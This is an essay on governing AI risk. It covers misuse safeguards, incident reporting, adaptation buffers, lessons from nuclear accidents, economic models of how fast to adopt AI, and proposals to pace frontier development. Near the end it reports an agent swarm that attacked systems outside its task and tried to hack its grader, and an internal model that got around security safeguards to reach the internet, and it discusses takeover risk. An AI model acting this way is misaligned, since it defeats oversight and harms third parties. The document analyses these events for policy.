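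Safeguards can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Fable 5 at first downgraded requests without notifying users. A security engineer could have received a weak answer and concluded that a program was safe. After a backlash, Anthropic promised to notify users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Determined users also find ways around the restrictions. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude to researchers in countries where the company offers no service. The operator returned within days and began using a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. One company's safeguards therefore add little if its rivals sell a similar capability without them. Anthropic has concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in the most advanced biology, and that only a programme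 for trusted users would be safe there.

Besides refusals, the risk of detection can deter misuse. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but detection could expose the whole operation. This is a reason to avoid contracts under which a developer keeps no record of what customers ask. The reseller's platform used such contracts to hide its traffic. Barak proposes a compromise in which only AI monitors can read the records, with strict rules on what they may report and how long anyone keeps the data. Another problem is who gains when a company decides whom to trust.

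### Reporting incidents

Other organisations can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Amodei also welcomes steps the White House took in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could prevent the mistaken retaliation described earlier, if each side believes what the other tells it.

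Such rules largely don't apply to military incidents. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not released its inquiry. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the result of an operation, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

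A reporting system also needs to record causes carefully. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) classifies the Minab attack as an AI incident while acknowledging that Claude's exact use is uncertain, and the explanation is AI-generated. Counting such entries to measure the danger of AI would mix confirmed failures with suspected ones. Aviation offers a better model. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, which gives investigators far more cases to learn from than crashes alone would.

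### Strengthening defences

Some attacks will succeed whatever developers do, so societies also need to become harder to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes this approach from changing what AI systems can do and treats resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from repairs, and partly because hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff. Cheap AI programmers would ease both problems. The agents in the Russian espionage case could rewrite malware faster than defenders could learn to recognise it, but this mainly defeats defences that look for known malware. AI could also help defenders repair the underlying flaw, which blocks every version of an attack that relies on it.

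Barak is less certain about biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection as well as information, and defenders can make each harder to obtain. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and rapid vaccine production would limit the damage from a successful attack and would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

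### The adaptation buffer

These defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer", meaning the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to models that almost anyone can use.

Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach forever. The most advanced model at any time needs enormous computing power, so a government can track who is building one. But the cost of reproducing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer a virus, keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough garden. A cost of $100 million would fall to $1 million in two years if it dropped tenfold a year, and in a little over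 four years if it dropped only threefold a year.

The Mythos release shows how the buffer works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals use a device with flaws that the model found in April 2026. The manufacturer needs three months to write patches, so hospitals can start installing them in July. How many hospitals are protected in time depends on how quickly they install the patches and when an openly available model gains the same hacking ability.

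| Open model catches up | Hospitals repaired, at 60 a month | Hospitals repaired, at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 (6-month buffer) | 180 | 300 |
| April 2027 (12-month buffer) | 540 | 900 |
| October 2027 (18-month buffer) | 900 | 1,000 |

With a 12-month buffer and the slower pace, 460 hospitals are still exposed when attackers get the tool. Another six months of delay would protect 360 more, as would working at the faster pace during the original 12 months. Hospitals could prepare to work that fast before the model existed, by listing their machines and planning when to switch them off. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as modest delays in their spread, because an early forecast effectively lengthens the buffer.

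The example assumes a fixed threat, but each new frontier model may find further flaws and start another buffer before the previous one ends. A new technique could also make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner does not claim that her approach would prevent a catastrophe if several threats arrived within a few years. She has even less confidence in it against loss of control, because the danger would come from the frontier model itself and could begin before the capability spread to anyone else.

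### How nuclear accidents changed policy

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on people's health. But American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years, partly because of the accident and partly because costs had been rising and demand for electricity had slowed. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Plants already under construction continued, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11 per cent in 1980 to 19 per cent in 1990. The accident made the decline in orders harder to reverse, mainly because new safety rules added cost and delay.

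The Three Mile Island accident also led the industry to improve its remaining plants. Within nine months it had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from their mistakes. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have closed every plant. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, although inspections were not the only cause.

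The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and UN agencies later estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, a figure that some researchers consider much too low. The Soviet government disclosed the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. Each country's politics shaped its response at least as much as the technical facts did. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their last reactors closed in 1990, even though none shared Chernobyl's design, while France kept building reactors.

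Abandoning a technology can also kill people. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more coal as a result. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. An AI ban that stopped useful medical systems could do similar harm.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI fails in several ways. Reactors are large and few, and an inspector can confirm that one has shut down. But a published AI model can run on any suitable computer, even after the company that made it closes. Other countries learned of the Chernobyl accident from its radiation, whereas after Minab nobody outside the military could establish what the software had done. Nuclear plants also take years to build, which gave regulators time to change the rules between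 generations, while a new AI model may arrive every few months.

Governments could replace nuclear power with coal or gas, but they are much less likely to give up AI that they consider essential to their security. An accident could therefore end civilian uses of AI while military ones continue. Nuclear regulators learned from accidents that left the rest of the world able to respond, whereas loss of control over a very capable AI system might leave nobody able to do so.

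Aviation regulators can ground one aircraft model without imposing a general ban. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. To do the same with AI, a government would need a register of where each model is in use, a legal power to suspend one model or one type of use, and an agreed test for allowing it back into use. It would also need to ensure that hospitals and power companies could keep working without the suspended model, because the suspension could otherwise cause another major incident.

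## Working out the best speed

Suspending a faulty AI system hurts the people it was helping, and slowing AI in general does so on a larger scale. Economists therefore treat speed as a choice, and the best speed is the one at which the added harm from going slightly faster would equal the added benefit. Most of their models cover either the time workers need to find new jobs or the chance of a catastrophe, so no single model gives an overall answer.

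### The same job losses, fast and slow

Suppose AI will take 100 jobs in a town, and other local employers can hire 50 more people a year. Each worker produces $40,000 a year in either the old job or a new one, and AI does each old job for $10,000 a year less than a worker. If all 100 jobs disappear at the start of the first year, 50 people find new work and the other 50 are unemployed until the second year. If 50 jobs disappear each year, everyone moves straight into a new one.

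| Over two years | All 100 jobs go in year 1 | 50 jobs go each year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work lost | 50 | 0 |
| Output lost to idleness | $2.0m | $0 |
| Savings from AI | $2.0m | $1.5m |
| Net gain | $0 | $1.5m |

Both paths eliminate the same jobs, but the slower one leaves the town $1.5 million better off. If employers could absorb all 100 people at once, going slowly would waste $500,000. The case for delay therefore depends on the limit on how many people employers can absorb at once, and raising that limit is an alternative to slowing down.

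Losing income suddenly also hurts a household more than losing the same amount gradually. Suppose a household earns $40,000 a year, and each halving of its income hurts it equally. Losing $20,000 in one year then hurts about 20 per cent more than losing $10,000 in each of two years. A household that could borrow would spread the loss, but few lenders accept a future job as security.

### Temporary taxes on automation

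Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, work out how far a government should slow a shock of this kind. They picture the economy as a set of islands, each a type of job. A new technology does the work on some islands ever more cheaply, which pushes down wages there. Workers leave for other islands at a slow, steady rate, so everyone gains in the end but some people are poorer for years. A temporary tax on the technology holds up wages on the affected islands while people leave. The best tax rate, *τ*, is a sum over groups of workers:

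*τ* = sum of (*W*/*M*) × *G* × *E*

*M* is total spending on the technology, and *W* is the group's total wages. *G* is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the group than to the average person, so 0.3 means 30 per cent more. *E* is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 per cent. If a group's wages equal spending on the technology and *G* and *E* are both 0.3, the group adds 9 percentage points to the tax. As people leave the affected jobs, *W* shrinks and the tax falls to zero.

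Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine American jobs, such as clerical and factory work, from 1986. They estimate that only 2.7 per cent of workers in automated jobs moved to other kinds of work each year. The best tax starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks, although the paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 7.5 to 10 per cent for the first decade. In the mildest case, the tax falls from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2010. Without the tax, automation makes the affected workers 1 to 3 per cent worse off over their lives and everyone else 8 per cent better off. The tax improves the result for affected workers by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 or 2.

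In the same model, halving the pace of technical progress lowers overall welfare by 0.42 per cent. Slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue, whereas a small tax deters only the uses that barely save money and raises revenue that the government can share out. This difference is a strong reason to set the speed of research and the speed of adoption separately, but only for a technology whose sole drawback is that it disrupts jobs.

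If officials could identify displaced workers, paying them directly would be better than any tax on technology, but that is difficult in practice. Lehr and Restrepo cite evidence that the US programme for workers displaced by trade paid them less than one cent for each dollar of lost earnings.

The model also omits a political weakness of gradual policies. From 1990 Colombia cut its import tariffs to international levels in two years, though Lehr and Restrepo calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level a decade later. The government had first planned a gradual reform, but dropped that plan because it feared that firms would not believe in it and that opponents would block it halfway.

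Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that private firms automate too fast even by the standard of economic efficiency, so the case for slowing automation does not depend on sympathy for the people who lose. A firm uses the market interest rate to weigh the cost of automating now against later profits. A displaced worker with no savings and rent to pay would give up far more future income for money today than that rate implies. Firms ignore this, so they cut workers' incomes just when workers can least afford it.

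Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the United States should slow automation so that half of it takes 22 years instead of 16. The tax that achieves this starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and reaches roughly zero in year 25. Automated workers gain 0.80 per cent, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. Society as a whole gains 0.20 per cent, far less than the 4 per cent in an earlier draft, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022). The government would have to give the average automated worker about $20,000 to help them as much as the tax does.

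Taxes of this size would hardly slow AI. The price of a given AI ability has been falling about tenfold a year, which would cancel a 10 per cent tax in about 15 days. The formula gives a higher tax for a faster shock, but a tax that just offset the falling price would soon be many times the cost of the AI. It would then work more like a ban on new uses, with the same problems of evasion.

Some economists want a lasting tax because they think firms automate too much as well as too soon. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who studied the US tax code, find that the least useful automation displaces workers while adding little to productivity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would charge each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it replaces workers. In the earlier example with ten firms, the charge is $31.50 a task. Each firm would then automate only to the level that maximises the industry's joint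 profits, regardless of who received the tax revenue. Tax officials would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, and records of AI purchases might help them find out. *The Reverse Big Push* adds that temporary subsidies for using AI alongside workers could be enough if doing so is profitable once most firms have adopted it. If automation is profitable whatever other firms do, the subsidies have to continue.

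### The queue for retraining

In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models the bottleneck as a queue for retraining. AI eventually does 35 per cent of work, on either a slow or a fast path. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and annual job losses peak at 2.6 per cent of the workforce. On the fast path, adoption takes 4.4 years and annual job losses peak at almost 9 per cent. Retraining can return at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce to employment each year, so the queue is longer on the fast path. A longer queue makes waiting less worthwhile, so more people give up and live on disability benefits or retire early.

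The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 per cent on the slow path to 26 per cent on the fast one. The extra workers who leave make up nearly 6 per cent of the whole workforce, although AI takes the same number of jobs on both paths.

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner. The fast path raises total output only if AI eventually makes labour at least 12.0 per cent more productive. That threshold falls to 7.2 per cent if the free time of people who stop working is valued at 58 per cent of their lost earnings, a figure Levy Yeyati takes from an experiment with job applicants. Estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply gains of about 4 to 9 per cent over ten years, so only gains at the top of that range would justify the faster path, and only if free time is counted. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the 7.2 per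 cent threshold to 3.4 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how much work AI takes over. If it does 45 per cent of work instead of 35, the threshold rises from 7.2 to 9.9 per cent. But much more capable AI would also bring larger gains. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, output is 32 per cent higher, well above either threshold. A fast transition would then score better in the model even though millions of people never worked again, because the model gives displaced workers no extra weight.

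Levy Yeyati also estimates how much one more displaced worker costs everyone else in the queue. The cost is 1.29 years of average earnings at the peak of the slow path, but only 0.46 five years later. A firm that automates at the peak does not bear this cost, so it has too little reason to wait.

Job losses can be sudden even when AI improves smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If people and machines work well together, firms replace people gradually. If mixed teams do worse than all-human or all-machine ones, firms keep their staff until machines produce more per dollar, then replace everyone at once. A tax at a constant rate would only postpone such a switch. To spread out the losses, a government would have to make different industries switch at different times.

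### Waiting to learn about a disaster

Delay also gives people time to learn whether a technology is safe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that might have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

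Suppose a sector produces *Q*ₒ a year with the old technology and *Q*ₙ with the new one, and these amounts grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ. Let *ρ* be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value in today's terms. The probability that the technology is disastrous is *p*, and if it is, the disaster arrives with a yearly chance of *λ*. The sector then gets stuck with probability *η* and suffers yearly damage of *d* times *Q*ₙ. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, it should adopt the new one when:

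*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *pλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, *pλη* is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The brackets hold everything a trapped sector would lose, which is the old technology's future output plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with *p* at 20 per cent, *λ* at 5 per cent and *η* at 50 per cent, so the chance of being trapped is 0.5 per cent a year. They set the discount rate at 4 per cent and the old growth rate at 2 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

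A better technology may need to spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with it. Damage that starts at $1 a year has a total present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and $500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. If the damage in a sector would be twice the new technology's output, then at the higher growth rate adoption cannot be worthwhile there until *p* has fallen below 8 per cent, which takes about 21 years without a disaster. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

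The argument is weakest in its account of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people more or raise the risk. If people learn mainly from use, a society would learn little by waiting, so it should start with a few sectors where mistakes do limited harm.

In this model, private firms adopt AI too early because they ignore harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media company. A single tax rate on all AI use can delay adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest either a separate tax for each sector or a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-harm sectors choose freely when to adopt AI and bars the others from adopting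 it until a set date.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

A disaster that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk people should accept for faster growth. Let *g* be the growth that AI adds to consumption each year, *δ* the yearly chance that it ends humanity, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

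*g* > *δ* × *v*

Americans implicitly value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent risk, another year brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so people should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. Jones says he made these risks up.

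People should eventually stop using AI even at the lower risk, because *v* rises as they get richer. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. If *γ* is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction over the whole period.

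Jones also considers a one-time gamble in which all the risk comes when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in that case.

| Benefit if AI succeeds | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, and the death rate halves | 95% | 30% | 27% |

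If *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because wealth can improve life only up to a limit. Longer life has no such limit and directly offsets the risk of death, so medicine is the strongest reason to hurry. A government could speed up medical uses of AI without speeding up everything else.

The formula also shows why people disagree about speed. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the extra growth, while someone who consumes $80,000 should accept less than 1 per cent. The poorer person's choice makes sense only if the growth reaches them.

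Jones leaves out any chance to make AI safer first. Houlden (2024) adds safety progress to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause is best. In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

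### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths, even if the treatments took decades to arrive, because they would arrive a year later. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and they would also wait longer for any help AI could give them. Pandemics and nuclear war remain possible in the meantime.

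In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses these costs to argue for speed. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it now would lengthen the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If medicine from superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

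Those limits compare launching now with never launching. A third option is to wait, which makes sense as long as safety research lowers the risk faster than people die of other causes. That is, the yearly fall in *x* should exceed *m* × (1 − *x*), where *m* is the yearly chance of dying anyway. Suppose *x* starts at 50 per cent and *m* is 2.5 per cent, which gives 40 remaining years. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. At 40 per cent a year, it is a little under five years. At only 1 per cent a year, it is better to launch at once. Bostrom's fuller model follows the same pattern, with delays usually under ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly.

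The constant death rate probably overstates the harm of delay. Fewer than 1 per cent of people now die each year, because most are far from the end of their lives. Using that figure for *m* roughly doubles the nine-year wait. Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

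Bostrom often favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* attributes this to the rapid safety gains researchers can make once they have real systems to study. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. According to *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he does not think the work implies specific policies.

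In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people would reject such gambles whatever their life expectancy, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the risk. This objection is serious because a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepted that people care about more than their own lifespans. He thinks concern for children favours waiting and concern for ageing parents favours speed.

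### Counting future generations

Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would use the same waiting rule, but *m* would be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from nine years to about 38. Deaths during the wait would still matter, but much less than the lives of everyone who might live later.

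Even on a long view, some risks are acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity, finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble. If the other threats are large and AI would reduce them, waiting also endangers future generations.

Jones finds that the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI extends life. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would live longer too. That result comes from adding up everyone's years of life, so that twice as many years are worth twice as much. Jones points out that his method treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain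 death of 10 per cent of people. The many people who think extinction is much worse should accept far less risk than these figures suggest.

*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that an AI takeover need not destroy the future's value, because AI could build a flourishing civilisation without humans. Concern for the distant future therefore need not favour delay. This argument depends on whether such systems would have lives worth living, which nobody knows. It also doesn't address the concerns of people who want their own descendants to survive.

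### If AI improves itself

Acemoglu and Lensman's calculation works only if the technology's growth rate stays below the discount rate of 4 per cent. Above that, future benefits and damages both add up to infinity, so the formula can't be used to find the best speed. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent a year. Their method of learning also fails, because a safe year with one model is poor evidence about a successor designed by that model.

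The models of job loss assume that displaced workers can move into other jobs. If AI learns new occupations as fast as people do, slowing adoption would mainly give a government time to set up income support. AI tutors might shorten the queue for retraining, but that would help only if employers still wanted to hire the people who completed it. A tax on firms that use AI would do little to slow research inside an AI company.

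Jones's result about wealth is more robust, since he already allows for unlimited consumption and finds that it justifies little extra risk when *γ* is 2 or more. His assumption that people can stop whenever the risk becomes too high is more doubtful, because the yearly risk might jump as AI becomes more capable, and a company might not know until later that it had passed the best stopping point.

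Self-improvement could make Bostrom's late pause both more productive and harder to time. Capable AI could do safety research, so a month of waiting might achieve as much as years of human work. But the pause has to happen after a system is capable enough to study and before it is too capable to control. If AI crosses that gap in a few weeks, developers would have to stop earlier, before it can do research without them, and would learn less from a weaker system.

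## Slowing or smoothing AI development and use

People who want to pause AI often disagree about what should stop. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak lists six activities that a pause might cover: training new and bigger models, improving current models after their first training, all AI research, only the research that makes models more capable, expanding the use of AI, and running existing models. Pausing the use of existing models would switch off services that more than a billion people use, while pausing the training of new and bigger models would not affect those people for months.

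Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping their progress. A government could pace or pause any of the following:

| What to slow | Outcomes it helps to avoid | How someone could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Loss of control; change that is too rapid | Inspect large datacentres, their chips and their electricity use |
| Improving existing models | Misuse; loss of control | Retest models regularly, with inspectors inside the company for unreleased ones |
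| All AI research | Loss of control; change that is too rapid | Very hard, because small experiments need few chips |
| AI research that AI does | Loss of control; power concentration, if one company would otherwise pull far ahead | Check company records of which model ran which job |
| Release of new models | Misuse | Easy for public release, but outsiders can't see who uses a model inside the company |
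| Adoption in particular sectors | Economic shock; failures in hospitals, courts and other high-stakes settings | Licences, audits and purchasing records, except in secret military work |

No single way of slowing AI protects against all four outcomes. If companies delay only the release of new models, their own staff can still use them for research, so the danger of losing control remains. If companies delay only training, other firms can keep replacing workers with existing models. Slower adoption helps those workers more directly, and in the economic models a small temporary tax works better than slower research. Slowing down does least to prevent power concentration. It mainly gives legislatures more time to write rules, and a gradual transition can still leave one person in command of a country's AI.

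Barak sees three possible reasons for a pause: safety research could catch up with capabilities, society and governments could adapt, and companies might stop cutting corners to stay ahead. He finds the first most convincing. He would not assume that governments would use the extra time, because they reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he suspects that AI may look more like climate change to them.

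### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause made little sense when an open letter proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown, for two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared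 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders could confirm whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He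 thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents a great deal of datacentre capacity from him. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the proposal a hoax. But Amodei notes that a later White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

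### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published Part 2, which outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and audit companies. They could block internal training as well as release.
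3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model that reached one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most novel part. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models do mundane jobs such as writing code that filters training data, as they have at Anthropic for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without humans intervening or understanding the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this stage has not been reached and is not inevitable, but may be closer than most institutions are ready for. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt it.

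He proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. An evaluator could check compliance fairly easily from records of which model did a job and when. But companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

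Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### What the companies did voluntarily

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Safety and security teams may use a new model during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

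The company also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety progress is disappointing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, were following. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

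In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day Part 2 appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and a limit, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

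### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 25 per cent faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company does as much as it could have done in 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. Over ten generations it would lose about four months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days per wait, so waiting delays progress most when models are improving fastest.

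Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might improve. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. But even if the true effect were twice as large, the 60-day rule would provide less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

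Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The six waits then add up to 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Amodei.

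These calculations treat delay as the only benefit. A wait also lets testers examine a model before it works on its successor, which could matter more than delaying research by a few weeks. But 14 days is short for that kind of examination, since METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took months.

### Pausing, pacing and steadier progress

Paul Christiano wants a pause rather than a slower pace because he thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, the 126-day delay would add a lot to the time left, but far too little for what Amodei has in mind.

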